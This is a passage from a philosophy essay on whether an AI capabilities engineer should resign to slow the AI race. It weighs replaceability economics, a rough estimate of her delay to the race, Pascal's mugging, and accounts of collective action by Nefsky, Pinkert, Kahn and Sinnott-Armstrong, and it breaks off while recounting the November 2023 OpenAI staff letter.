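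This is a good explanation of why George may refuse, but it depends on what George happens to care about. A chemist who had never thought much about weapons would have no commitment to betray, and it would be strange if that left him with less reason to refuse. People might also die because a more zealous man took the job, and they could fairly ask why George's integrity should count for more than their lives. The engineer can appeal to integrity if she deeply opposes the race, but it doesn't follow that her less thoughtful colleagues should leave.

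### How much of her work would a replacement do?

Both versions of George's story assume that a replacement is certain, but in an ordinary labour market replacement is usually partial. Rossa O'Keeffe-O'Donovan explains why in *What does economics tell us about replaceability?* (2014), written for the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours. He asks how many extra jobs result when one more person enters an occupation, and the same reasoning works in reverse when someone leaves.

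When the engineer resigns, AI companies have one fewer person to choose from, which raises pay very slightly. Higher pay draws other people into the work, but it also leads companies to want slightly fewer staff, so the newcomers only partly replace the engineer.

How much they fill depends on two elasticities. Let *S* be the percentage by which the number of people willing to do the work rises when pay goes up by 1 percent. Let *D* be the percentage by which the number of staff that companies want to employ falls. If pay rises by *p* percent, the extra recruits and the lost jobs must together account for the one person who left:

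5,000 × (*D* + *S*) × *p*/100 = 1

fall in employment = 5,000 × *D* × *p*/100 = *D*/(*D* + *S*)

If both elasticities are 1, pay rises by 0.01 percent, or $40 a year for someone who earns $400,000, and employment falls by half a worker. We can think of half a worker as a 50 percent chance that the workforce is one person smaller.

| Labour market | *D* | *S* | Fall in employment |
|---|---|---|---|
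| Companies employ a fixed number of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Workers respond to pay more than companies do | 1 | 3 | 0.25 |
| Workers and companies respond equally | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Companies respond to pay more than workers do | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Companies hire everyone who is good enough | very large | 1 | close to 1 |

Medical training in Britain is close to the top row, because the number of places is roughly fixed. If one student turns down a place, another gets it. An example from Kuhn's *Replaceability arguments are overblown* belongs in the bottom row. Kuhn believes the trading firm Jane Street hires every qualified person it can find, so if you don't work there, nobody takes your place. One commenter on his post doubts that replacement is ever that low, because a firm will loosen its standard for "qualified" a little as people leave the field. Another, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours,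 suggests that one more person looking for work in a field typically adds between 0.2 and 0.8 jobs.

That range is only a rule of thumb. 80,000 Hours warns that economists know little about the elasticities in particular industries. But the engineer's resignation would have no effect on the number of people employed only in an unusual labour market.

She could miss this if she thinks only about her own company, which can probably fill her post by hiring from a competitor. The competitor then has a vacancy, which it may fill from a third company. The number of people in the race recovers only if somebody joins from outside it, so *S* has to measure how readily outsiders join.

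Partial replacement weakens her claim that someone else would do her work, but not her claim that the race has more people than it needs. If 4,000 are enough and her 4,999 colleagues are staying, her resignation makes no difference to the catastrophe, whether or not anyone replaces her.

### If the replacement is less careful

The formula assumes that the engineer and her replacement are equally good at the job. If the replacement is less productive, her resignation slows the race more. For example, if there is a 50 percent chance that someone replaces her and that person would do 80 percent as much work, the expected loss is 60 percent of her output.

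But a replacement might also be less careful. The online forum post *Do you work at an AI lab?* urges staff at AI companies to resign. One commenter replied that their replacements would probably be almost as good at the research but care far less about the danger. The commenter gave no evidence for this, but we can work out how much less careful a replacement would have to be for the objection to succeed.

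When the engineer resigns, the harm she does goes away. With probability *S*/(*D* + *S*), the harm a replacement does takes its place. So her resignation increases the expected harm only if

harm done by the replacement ÷ harm done by her > (*D* + *S*)/*S*

George's replacement is certain, so he has to be only slightly more harmful than George. If there is a 50 percent chance that someone replaces the engineer, that person has to be more than twice as harmful as she is, and if the chance is 20 percent, more than five times as harmful. Venkatesh points out that the two considerations could cancel out for George, because his rivals might turn the job down but might also do more dangerous research. On these assumptions, they would cancel out if there were an 80 percent chance of a replacement who was 1.25 times as harmful.

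Whether one engineer could be twice as harmful as another depends on where the danger comes from. If it comes mainly from speed, caution hardly matters, because two people who finish the same training code in the same week do about equal harm. Caution matters much more if the danger comes from skipped tests and unreported warning signs, but only if the engineer acts on it. The commenter hoped that worried staff would one day persuade their bosses to pause, and an engineer who would never say anything does no more to bring that about than a replacement who doesn't care.

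### Choosing for everyone who reasons alike

So far the engineer has taken her colleagues' choices as given. But some of them may be reasoning exactly as she is. If 1,500 of the 5,000 think as she does, they may all stay or all leave. If they all left and nobody replaced them, only 3,500 people would remain, which is too few for the catastrophe to happen. Some philosophers conclude that she should choose as if she were choosing for all 1,500. Evidential decision theory implies this if her choice is strong evidence of theirs.

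Correlated choice is different from asking "what if everyone did that?", a test that goes back to Kant. Barry and Øverland explain two problems with that test. First, the answer depends on how you describe the act. You might be unable to accept everyone's working on dangerous AI, but able to accept everyone's doing so whenever it makes no difference. Second, the test can ignore what people will actually do. In Glover's example, I may be unable to want everyone to be heavily armed, but it doesn't follow that I should go unarmed when everyone around me carries a gun. Correlated choice avoids the second problem because it covers only people whose decisions really are correlated with the researcher's.

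Carlsmith considers the argument as it applies to companies. The race looks like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing but all do worse if they all race. So perhaps a company should follow whatever policy it wants every competitor to follow. He replies that some current and potential competitors have beliefs and aims that suggest they would race even if everyone else agreed to stop. They reason differently from a cautious company, so its decision to stop would not be evidence that they will stop. He adds that a company could instead ask what these competitors would do if they had better values, but he finds this a less natural way to decide.

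He is right that such competitors are not correlated with a cautious company, but this defeats the argument only if there are enough of them to cause the catastrophe alone. In the engineer's case, if 4,200 people will race regardless, the other 800 can't prevent it by leaving together. If only 3,500 will, the other 1,500 can prevent it, as long as nobody replaces them. If newcomers replace half of those who leave, about 2,000 people would have to leave. A chief executive who is determined to race also needs staff, and even if his choice isn't correlated with the engineer's, his employees' choices might be.

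If she chooses for everyone like her, she must still decide whether they should all leave. The people who think as she does are probably among the most worried, and if there are too few of them to stop the race, it will continue without them. They might do more good by all staying and demanding a pause.

A person who doubts that her choice is evidence of anyone else's can still try to persuade them. Parfit says you may have failed to do what you ought even if you did the best you could given what everyone else was doing. You should also have asked whether you belonged to a group that could have done something better together, and whether you could have persuaded the others to do it. The engineer may be right that resigning alone would achieve nothing, and still be at fault if she never asked her colleagues whether they would leave with her.

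## Estimating one AI researcher's effect on the race

Several arguments so far depend on how much the engineer's resignation would slow the race, which nobody has measured. We can estimate it roughly by multiplying a few figures. Most of them are guesses, but writing them down makes it easier to see which ones matter.

### A delay of about two hours

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
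| Staff advancing AI capabilities | 5,000 | Part of the example |
| Elasticity of progress with respect to staff | 0.4 | Assumption, close to one published estimate |
| Time until AI could cause a catastrophe | 3 years | Assumption |
| Fall in the chance of human extinction from a year's delay | 1 percentage point | Invented |
| People alive | 8 billion | Known, rounded |
| Lives AI would save per year once it arrives | 6 million | Invented, about a tenth of all deaths in a year |

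The elasticity is the percentage by which progress slows if the number of staff falls by 1 percent and nothing else changes. The engineer is 0.02 percent of the staff, so progress would be 0.008 percent slower without her:

delay = (1 ÷ 5,000) × 0.4 × 3 years = 0.00024 years ≈ 2.1 hours

The two-hour delay is an average. Her absence would usually delay nothing, but it would occasionally delay a release by weeks. A buffer would lower that average.

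One percentage point of eight billion people is 80 million, so a year's delay would avert 80 million deaths in expectation. Her 0.00024 years of delay would avert about 19,000. If other people end up doing half of her work, the number falls to about 9,600, and if they do 90 percent of it, to about 1,900.

### What a year of delay is worth

Delay also postpones the good that AI would do. If a year's delay means that six million people die whom AI would have saved, her resignation leads to about 1,400 deaths before we allow for replacement. Replacement reduces this number by the same proportion as the benefit, because it shortens the delay. The table gives the expected net number of deaths that her resignation prevents. A minus sign means that it causes deaths.

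| Effect of a year's delay on the chance of extinction | No replacement | Half replaced | 90 percent replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 1 percentage point | 17,760 | 8,880 | 1,776 |
| Falls by 0.1 points | 480 | 240 | 48 |
| Falls by 0.05 points | −480 | −240 | −48 |
| Rises by 0.1 points | −3,360 | −1,680 | −336 |

The sign never changes within a row because the engineer's replaceability affects only how much good or harm she does by resigning, unless her replacement would be less careful than she is. Whether resigning does good or harm depends on the value of a year of delay. With these figures, delay does more good than harm if a year of it lowers the chance of extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points, which is six million divided by eight billion.

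One percentage point is a generous guess for someone who accepts the forecasting tournament's estimate of a 3 percent chance of extinction this century, because it implies that a single year of delay would remove a third of the risk. If the year removed only a fiftieth, the risk would fall by 0.06 points and the engineer would do slightly more good by staying. For someone who agrees with Hubinger that the risk is above 10 percent, leaving would do more good even if the year removed only a hundredth of it.

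The expert survey by Saeri and colleagues offers some indirect evidence. The experts put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities within five years at 21.5 percent if current practices continue. They thought practical precautions would reduce the harm but leave its chance above 10 percent. If precautions work, extra time to take them has some value. But the estimates covered disasters far smaller than extinction, and the survey had no question about delay. A year's delay might not make anyone safer if companies just did the same things more slowly.

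### How many people share the work

OpenAI and Anthropic together may employ more than 13,000 people. OpenAI planned to grow from about 4,500 employees to 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to a *Financial Times* report summarised in Dear Hueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026). Anthropic's revenue was $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and $6.6 million per employee over the latest 12 months, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 5,000 employees, but the real number should be somewhat higher because the $33 billion leaves out three months.

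Many of these people don't advance AI capabilities. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, found that growth in hiring for sales work was concentrated in technical roles that help clients use AI, so even a technical job title is weak evidence that someone advances capabilities. Epoch AI also warns that staff counts are hard to compare, because OpenAI's total includes support staff whose counterparts at Google may not be counted in the figure for its AI division.

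If about 40 percent of the 13,000 worked on capabilities, these two companies alone would account for the engineer's 5,000 colleagues, without counting Google, Meta, xAI or any company in China. A workforce of 10,000 would halve the delay to about an hour. Rapid hiring would have a similar effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have been growing two- to threefold a year. If there were 5,000 staff in the first year, 15,000 in the second and 45,000 in the third, while progress kept a steady pace, the engineer's share would shrink each year and her total effect would again be about an hour.

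The example assumes that all 5,000 researchers are equally productive, but real researchers are not. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains they could explain to just two changes, so a few people may account for a large part of the progress. If the 50 most productive people did half of the work, losing one of them would cause a delay of more than four days, while losing one of the other 4,950 would cause a delay of about an hour. Nobody outside the companies knows how unequal the contributions are. Cunningham and colleagues ask the companies to publish staff numbers by seniority and role, because a total headcount doesn't show such differences.

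### Staff or computing power

The elasticity figure of 0.4 is easier to check, because a company's spending gives some indication of what it thinks staff are worth. If another million dollars would bring more progress when spent on researchers than on chips, the company should hire more researchers and buy fewer chips until an extra dollar brings the same progress either way. Cunningham and colleagues show that an input's share of spending then equals its elasticity. They cite a 2024 estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which implies an elasticity of about 0.33. If companies don't spend their money well, the share reflects only what they believe researchers are worth.

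Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, use the same principle but get 0.8, which would make the delay 4.2 hours. They calculated their figure from 2017 data on payroll's share of the output of American research and development organisations in general. It probably overstates how much today's AI companies depend on staff. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in February 2026 that computing power made up most of AI companies' expenses.

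The share of staff in spending may since have fallen further. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing power and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of almost $40 billion a year. If half of this went on research and the rest on serving customers, and 5,000 staff cost $1 million each, including shares (both guesses), staff would account for $5 billion out of $25 billion. The elasticity would then be at most 0.2, since not all staff do research, and the engineer's delay would be about an hour.

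Two other effects could make it even shorter. First, people who work in parallel partly repeat each other's work, so in the model in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), doubling the research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If 1 percent more effort brings only 0.5 percent more progress, we have to halve whatever elasticity we got from spending. Second, a colleague can still find an idea the engineer would have had. If easy ideas are running out, the one she leaves behind will help somebody else catch up.

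All of these figures describe a small change from current conditions, and they could be badly wrong if research needs staff and computing power in fixed proportions. If computing power is then the scarce input, an extra researcher only lengthens the queue for chips, and the engineer's resignation delays nothing. If researchers are scarce, the elasticity is 1 and the delay is 5.3 hours.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labor in AI research. The elasticity is zero when the two must be used in fixed proportions and above 1 when they replace each other easily. They looked at how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their computing power per employee as computing power became cheaper relative to pay. Their first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second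 model measured computing power by the number of experiments a company could run at the scale of its largest models, because bigger models need bigger tests. It gave −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero.

We cannot tell from the data which model is right, because they cover only 27 yearly observations from four companies and the headcounts don't separate researchers from other staff. The study also assumes that every company always used a third as much computing power for research as for training its models. That figure comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a different estimate, that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went on experiments and 10 percent on final training runs. The two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio would matter little if it stayed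 constant over the years, but nobody knows whether it did.

### If a rival sets the pace

The two-hour estimate treats the 5,000 staff as one team, although they work for competitors. Suppose instead that five companies have 1,000 technical staff each and learn nothing from each other, and that the date of the catastrophe depends only on the leader. The engineer's resignation then delays the catastrophe by 10.5 hours if she works for the leader, where she is a thousandth of the technical staff, and not at all if she works for another company. If she has no idea which company will lead, her expected effect is a fifth of 10.5 hours, or 2.1 hours, the same as if all 5,000 staff were one team.

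So her effect depends on where she works, but rivals don't eliminate it. Rivals also limit what a larger group could do. If the leading company's entire staff resigned, the second company would soon reach the point where the leader had stopped and continue from there. Even if every company that keeps its models private stopped at the same time, the delay might not be long. Epoch AI found that the best openly available model was only six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

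These gaps might widen if the leaders slowed down, because followers partly learn from them. Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers. To the extent that they do, slowing Anthropic would also slow its rivals.

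A bigger difficulty is that the engineer's resignation delays only her own company, at least at first, and delaying one company may not be worth as much as delaying all of them. If the leader is more careful than the company behind it, slowing the leader reduces the time it has to make its systems safe before that company catches up. A year's delay at the leader alone could then raise the risk of extinction, even if a year's delay across the industry would lower it.

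Anthropic takes a similar view of its own position. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's filing for its share sale as saying that it will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does, and that it will lose to its rivals unless it gets AI to do the work of improving AI. The company has a commercial interest in telling investors this, so the filing is weak evidence that slowing down while others continue would be useless or harmful.

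### When AI does most of the research

AI systems already do much of the work that the engineer's colleagues did in 2024. Citing an updated version of the filing, Rai reported in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* (November 2026) that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September. In April, the value of Claude's work inside Anthropic, at the prices customers pay, overtook the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. That value rose more than 250-fold between January and September, equivalent to doubling every month.

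OpenAI's figures also suggest this. In a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 worth a day by late August. At the August rate, that is around $150,000 over a working year, which is probably less than the researcher's pay.

The estimate can include these systems by counting them as extra staff. FAI's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (2026), a think-tank essay, predicted that the effective workforce of each leading company would soon grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands. If AI systems did as much work as 95,000 people, the engineer would be one of 100,000, and her resignation would delay the catastrophe by about six minutes.

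But this treats AI systems and people as interchangeable, when they may do different parts of the work. Suppose a study takes nine weeks of coding and one week of deciding what to test. If AI can do the coding in a day, decisions take up almost all the remaining time, so a second person to share them would speed up the study a lot, while even faster coding would hardly help. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research this way, as a set of tasks that all have to be done, with a shrinking share that only people can do. While that share lasts, automation could raise the elasticity for human staff from 0.4 towards 1.

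Even then, the delay might not get longer, because the engineer's larger effect on the pace of the work might last for less time. With an elasticity of 1 and three years to go, the delay would be 5.3 hours. If automation also shortened the three years to one, it would be only about 1.8 hours.

The evidence so far supports both pictures. According to Rai, Anthropic's engineers now spend more of their time directing and reviewing Claude's work, and the company's headcount has grown more than fivefold since the end of 2024. A company that could replace people entirely would have less reason to hire so many, although some of the new staff work in sales. But humans may not direct research for much longer. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, made better decisions about AI research than human researchers 64 percent of the time, up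 from 50 percent for models from 2025.

Code output can grow much faster than the pace of progress. Anthropic's engineers contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but in the company's early 2026 survey, staff thought AI had made them about four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even this estimate is very likely too high. In another survey, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

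Cunningham and colleagues also use the fourfold figure to examine whether AI progress would now keep accelerating even if companies added no more people or chips. They measure progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI into one score, and estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point made research at least 15 percent more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is roughly 4. That is below the threshold, but Cunningham and colleagues think the return per point is increasing. In a note on the paper, METR (2026), a research organisation where two of them work, adds that a long and rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out. The least certain part of the model is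 how much improvements in AI speed up research.

Such an acceleration need not magnify the engineer's two hours. Suppose AI systems take over the research completely and the supply of chips stays fixed. How fast the systems improve then depends only on how good they already are, so if the engineer's absence delays the point at which they take over the research by two hours, it delays every later stage by two hours as well. If the supply of chips instead grows on a schedule that doesn't depend on the systems' progress, they can make up some of the lost time.

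### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

The figure of 19,000 deaths comes from multiplying a very small probability by eight billion lives. If a year's delay lowers the chance of extinction by one percentage point, the engineer's two hours of delay lower it by about 1 in 420,000. Many people distrust any argument that multiplies so small a chance by so many lives.

A thought experiment called Pascal's mugging shows why. A stranger asks for your wallet and promises to bring you a fabulous reward tomorrow. You are almost certain that he is lying, but however small you think the chance is that he will keep his promise, he can offer a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet worthwhile in expectation. It would be foolish to hand it over, so there seems to be something wrong with always multiplying chances by stakes.

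By the standards of this debate, though, a chance of 1 in 420,000 is not especially small. It is higher than the one-in-a-million chance that Parfit said a nuclear engineer should take seriously, and more than 200 times his figure for the chance of deciding a presidential election. Even if other people would have done 90 percent of her work without her, the chance would be about 1 in 4.2 million.

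If we ignored every chance below some cut-off, the verdict would depend on how we divide up her choices. Three years contain about 750 working days, and each day's work accounts for a chance of only about 1 in 310 million. A cut-off of 1 in 10 million would exclude each day's chance but not the three-year total, so she ought to resign even though it would be fine to go to work on any given day.

The mugger can raise the reward as much as he likes without offering any evidence. Something similar happens if we count people who have not yet been born, because the stakes grow while the engineer's evidence about the race stays the same. If extinction would prevent eight trillion future lives, and preventing a life counts as a death, her resignation averts 19 million deaths instead of 19,000. The six million lives that AI could save each year then hardly affect the comparison.

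The more serious weakness in the engineer's case is that the one-percentage-point figure is made up. A voter can be wrong about which candidate is better, but he can look at their records. Suppose the engineer thinks that a year's delay either lowers the chance of extinction by one point or raises it by one point, perhaps because it lets a reckless company catch up. On the earlier figures, resigning does more good than harm in expectation only if she is more than about 54 percent confident that delay lowers the risk. If she is 60 percent confident, her resignation prevents about 2,400 deaths in expectation, and if she is 50 percent confident, it causes about 1,400. It is hard to think of any evidence she could use to decide between those two levels of confidence.

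## Refusing when one refusal changes nothing

Suppose the engineer decides that a delay would probably do good and that she ought to stop helping the race along. On the earlier figures, her resignation would delay it by about two hours, and a thousand resignations would delay it by about three months. So the inefficacy problem also arises for someone who wants to refuse. She would give up a job she enjoys, and the race would almost certainly end the same way. If all thousand people reasoned like this, nobody would leave.

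### Helping without making a difference

Such a refusal can still have a point if Nefsky is right that an act can help without making a difference. *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017) explains which contributions help and which don't. In one example, a driver adds money to her parking meter even though she knows that it is already paid until six o'clock and that parking is free after that. The police see that the meter has time on it past six and don't give her a ticket. Her coins are part of the cause, but they are superfluous, because she was never going to get a ticket for a lack of money in the meter.

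James Fanciullo sets out Nefsky's exact condition in *What Is the Point of Helping?* It covers any act X that could be part of what causes an outcome Y. Your act is non-superfluous if and only if, when you act, Y might still fail to happen at least partly because too few people do X. That requires three things to be possible:

1. Y happens.
2. Y doesn't happen.
3. Y doesn't happen, and a shortage of acts of X is at least part of the reason.

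If the condition holds, your act could help, and Nefsky thinks this gives you a moral reason to do it.

Suppose again that the race ends in catastrophe if at least 4,000 of the 5,000 staff keep working, so 1,001 resignations would prevent it. Suppose also that nobody replaces the people who leave. So far 600 have resigned and several hundred are undecided. Here X is resigning and Y is preventing the catastrophe. The engineer's resignation could be part of what prevents it, and the effort could also fail because too few people resign. So she could help by resigning, even though the final number will almost certainly not be exactly 1,001.

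If 1,300 people end up leaving, she will have helped. If only 900 do, she won't have, but she still had a reason to try, because the reason depends on what was possible when she acted.

According to Asker, Nefsky thinks the strength of the reason depends on how much is at stake, how much the act could contribute, and how open the outcome is. The reason is strongest when success and failure are about equally likely.

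Suppose the engineer thinks that the number of other people who resign is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 2,000. Her resignation is pivotal only if exactly 1,000 others leave, a 1 in 2,001 chance. But there is about a 50 percent chance that enough people leave and that she is one of those who prevent the catastrophe, which gives her a strong reason to resign on Nefsky's account. Kagan's approach also gives her a strong reason, since a 1 in 2,001 chance of saving eight billion people is worth about four million lives in expectation. The two accounts give different answers when an act has no real chance of being pivotal. This could happen if no precise number of acts separates success from failure, which Nefsky believes is possible.

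### When the outcome is already settled

Nefsky's condition gives the engineer no reason to resign if nothing depends on resignations any more:

| Situation | Could her resignation help? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| 600 people have left and hundreds are undecided | Yes | The effort could succeed, or fail for lack of resignations |
| The other 4,999 are certain to stay | No | It can't succeed |
| 1,200 people have left for good | No | It can't fail |
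| A law is certain to stop the race in time | No | It can't fail |
| Employers instantly replace everyone who leaves | No | Resignations can't be part of what prevents the catastrophe |

In her 2023 paper, Nefsky calls cases "open" if the outcome still depends on what people do, and "closed" if it doesn't. She imagines a version of Parfit's desert example in which Bill Gates has installed a perfectly reliable machine that will fill the water cart to the top after everyone has had a chance to contribute. She thinks you have much less reason to give up your pint here than in the original, and perhaps none. A theory is missing something if it implies that your reason is the same in both cases.

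Many people nevertheless feel that it can be wrong to take part in an inevitable harm. Nefsky shares this feeling about Parfit's torturers, and thinks there is some reason not to turn the dial even if you are the last to do so and the victims will suffer just as much anyway. But she treats this as a separate problem, which also includes the case of George and the chemical weapons job. Her account of helping is about harms that people could still prevent together. If the engineer is certain that the race can't be slowed, she needs some other reason to leave.

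Few people are entitled to be certain that the outcome is settled. If 1,500 of the engineer's colleagues each predict that the others will stay, each may conclude that the outcome is settled, but it isn't while any of them could still change their minds. Nefsky also distinguishes the reasons a person has in fact from the reasons she has given what she knows. An engineer who can't tell whether the outcome is settled still has a reason of the second kind to resign, because as far as she knows, resigning could help.

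### Blocs, machines and weak reasons

Fanciullo thinks Nefsky's condition implies that we have reasons to act when we don't. He changes the desert example so that you are the only person with a pint, and a single machine will release either 9,999 pints or nothing into the cart. Adding your pint seems pointless, because nobody will notice it if the machine releases the water, and it is far too little to relieve anyone's thirst if the machine doesn't. But the men might still go thirsty for lack of water, so Nefsky's condition seems to hold.

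Nefsky could reply that her condition is about a shortage of *acts*, and machines don't act. Fanciullo then imagines 9,999 machines, each as likely to release a pint as a person in the original story. It would be odd if replacing the people with machines took away any good reason you had to add your water. He makes that result harder to accept by supposing that everyone else on Earth will die without the water.

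The reply isn't available in a similar case about resignations. Suppose 1,100 of the engineer's colleagues will resign if, and only if, one respected manager does, and nobody else is thinking of resigning. If the manager resigns, there will be more than enough resignations without hers. If he stays, she will be the only one to resign. Her resignation makes no difference either way, but the effort could still fail because too few people resign, and resigning is certainly an act. Nefsky's condition therefore implies that she could help. Many people will think she should wait to see what the manager does, or try to persuade him to resign.

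Asker instead argues that a reason to help can be very weak, and that Nefsky's objection to relying on tiny chances applies to helping too. Animal suffering on factory farms could fall because governments ban some farming methods or companies invest in other foods. Even if shoppers do bring about the change, many other things will have contributed, so a person who gives up meat has only a small chance of making a small contribution. Nefsky could insist that any non-superfluous contribution gives a strong reason, but Asker points out that Kagan could just as well insist that any chance of making a difference does.

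The engineer's case resembles the farming one. The race could slow because of a new law, a shortage of chips or a frightening accident. If resignations are likely to play only a minor part, her reason to resign may be too weak to justify giving up her income. Asker grants that Nefsky's account still has one advantage over Kagan's, since it can give people a reason to act even where there are no thresholds. The enormous stakes of an AI catastrophe would strengthen her reason to resign, but they would do so on Kagan's account too.

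### Refusing often enough

In *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, Nefsky argues that the obligation to help is usually "imperfect", meaning that you have to avoid the collectively harmful kind of act often enough, but not on every occasion. Ms Green may take her rare drive to the woods, while Ms Lavish does wrong by driving for fun week after week. Nefsky thinks this fits cases where no single act is likely to change the outcome.

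This is hard to apply to a job. If no single day of work on AI is wrong, the engineer can always put off resigning until tomorrow. Nefsky allows that a pattern of behaviour could be wrong even if none of the acts in it is, so the engineer might do wrong by never resigning, even if there is no particular day on which she must resign. Since she works on AI full-time, her contribution looks more like Ms Lavish's than Ms Green's. Someone who spends a few months on a capabilities project before moving to other work may be closer to Ms Green.

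### Being ready to act if others would

Pinkert (2015), in *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, looks at closed cases, where Nefsky's account has least to offer. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river. Each employs 100 people, and a community of 100 lives by fishing downstream. Waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish, and waste from the second does no further damage. If only one factory switches to a clean process, the other undercuts it and puts it out of business. The number of people who keep their livelihoods depends on what both owners do:

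| | Ben pollutes | Ben produces cleanly |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann pollutes** | 200 | 100 |
| **Ann produces cleanly** | 100 | 300 |

Pinkert adds that each owner would pollute even if the other produced cleanly, and that both know this. Ann would then only make things worse by producing cleanly, because 100 of her workers would lose their jobs and the fish would still die. The same is true for Ben. If the right act is the one with the best consequences, both act rightly by polluting, although together they could have saved another 100 livelihoods.

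Kagan accepts such results but thinks the cases are rare. Pinkert thinks they are fairly common in markets where other traders will make any sale that one person refuses. For example, a rich warlord who arms child soldiers may buy as many weapons as his strategy requires, at almost any price. A dealer who refuses to supply him knows that someone else will.

Pinkert's solution considers what Ann and Ben *would* do as well as what they actually do. He thinks that when people who know all the relevant facts together produce a needlessly bad result, there must be something morally objectionable about at least some of them, even if none acts wrongly. So he requires people to do what is best in the circumstances and to be people who would do what is best if others acted differently. Ann fails this test because she would pollute even if Ben stopped. If she would have stopped when he did, Ben could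 have saved the fish by stopping, and it would have been wrong for him to pollute.

Pinkert presents this as a requirement of moral virtue, meaning that a good person reliably does the right thing, and for the right reasons. The engineer says she stays because resigning alone would achieve nothing. She can test this by asking whether she would leave if 1,000 of her colleagues had already gone and her resignation would prevent the catastrophe. If she would stay for the salary even then, inefficacy isn't really what keeps her in the job.

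If enough of her colleagues would pass the test, it could also lead them to leave. Once 1,000 have left, someone who passes it will become the 1,001st. Knowing this, the 1,000th person also has a reason to leave, and so does each person before her, back to the first. But this works only if people can see what the others have done and know that enough of those who remain would follow. If they all have to decide at once, each may be ready to follow while nobody goes first, and Pinkert accepts that his approach has limits in such cases. The staff of an AI company can talk to each other, however, and someone who is ready to leave gives the others no reason to go if she never tells anyone.

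### Restraint, organising and the Sunday drive

The political theorist Elizabeth Kahn (2023), in *Essentially Aggregative Harm, Restraint, and Collectivization*, argues that people who contribute to essentially aggregative harms should organise as well as hold back. These harms result from many acts that nobody deliberately coordinates, and they are worse than the sum of any wrongful harms traceable to individual acts. Her examples include climate change, gentrification and excessive risk in financial markets. The race between AI companies seems to fit, since nobody coordinates it. A single company's conduct fits less well, because a company can make decisions and answer for them.

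Kahn asks which principles people could justify to one another, on the realistic assumption that many won't comply. She defends two duties:

- **Collectivization.** Contributors should work towards institutions that can prevent the harm reliably, fairly and efficiently in the long term, adjusting what they do to what others are doing.
- **Restraint.** If serious harm is close and those institutions would come too late, contributors should also avoid the acts that are likely to combine to cause it, as long as holding back could help.

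The duty of restraint builds on Nefsky's account of helping. Other considerations can outweigh both this duty and the duty to organise, which Kahn thinks is usually the more important of the two.

Whether the engineer has a duty to stop contributing therefore depends partly on timing. If AI could cause a catastrophe within three years and an international agreement would take ten, she should stop now, provided this could help. If the danger is 30 years away, she could stay in her job for now and put her effort into campaigning for regulation.

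Walter Sinnott-Armstrong would excuse her from restraint altogether. In *It's Not My Fault* (2005), he considers many principles that might explain why a Sunday drive for pleasure is wrong, and argues that none does. The drive is neither necessary nor sufficient for any of the harm from climate change. He thinks the problem is too large for individuals to solve by changing how they live, so governments have to solve it and individuals should press them to act. He thinks someone may enjoy the drive while campaigning for a law against it.

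Sinnott-Armstrong discusses an act that makes no difference but is still a cause of harm. Three people are enough to push a car off a cliff with a passenger locked inside, five are already pushing, and you join them. He says you are one of the causes of the passenger's death because you intend the harm and because what you do is unusual. A Sunday driver intends no harm and does something ordinary. The engineer doesn't intend a catastrophe either, but her work is unusual, since only 5,000 people in the world do it, so his defence of the driver is weaker when applied to her.

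Nefsky agrees with him that the single drive isn't wrong. But she doesn't agree that people have no obligation to drive less, because that obligation may concern what they do over time. She also points out that political action has the same problem as driving less. Thousands of signatures on a petition might change a government's decision, but one more probably won't. So if the engineer needn't resign because her resignation makes no difference, it is unclear why she should sign a petition.

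Sinnott-Armstrong's advice can still make sense if political action is easier than resigning or achieves more when it works. Signing a letter takes a few minutes, and a law would bind the engineer's replacement and her employer's rivals, whom her resignation wouldn't stop. But a driver can both give up driving and campaign, while the engineer may have to choose. If she resigns, she can no longer sign as an employee, and her being an employee may be the main reason anyone would notice her name.

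### The OpenAI letter of November 2023

AI staff have shown that they can force a company to change course when nearly all of them act together. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees published a letter demanding that the directors resign and reinstate Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, who had quit in protest. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered both men jobs and, according to the letter, would hire the rest of the staff too.

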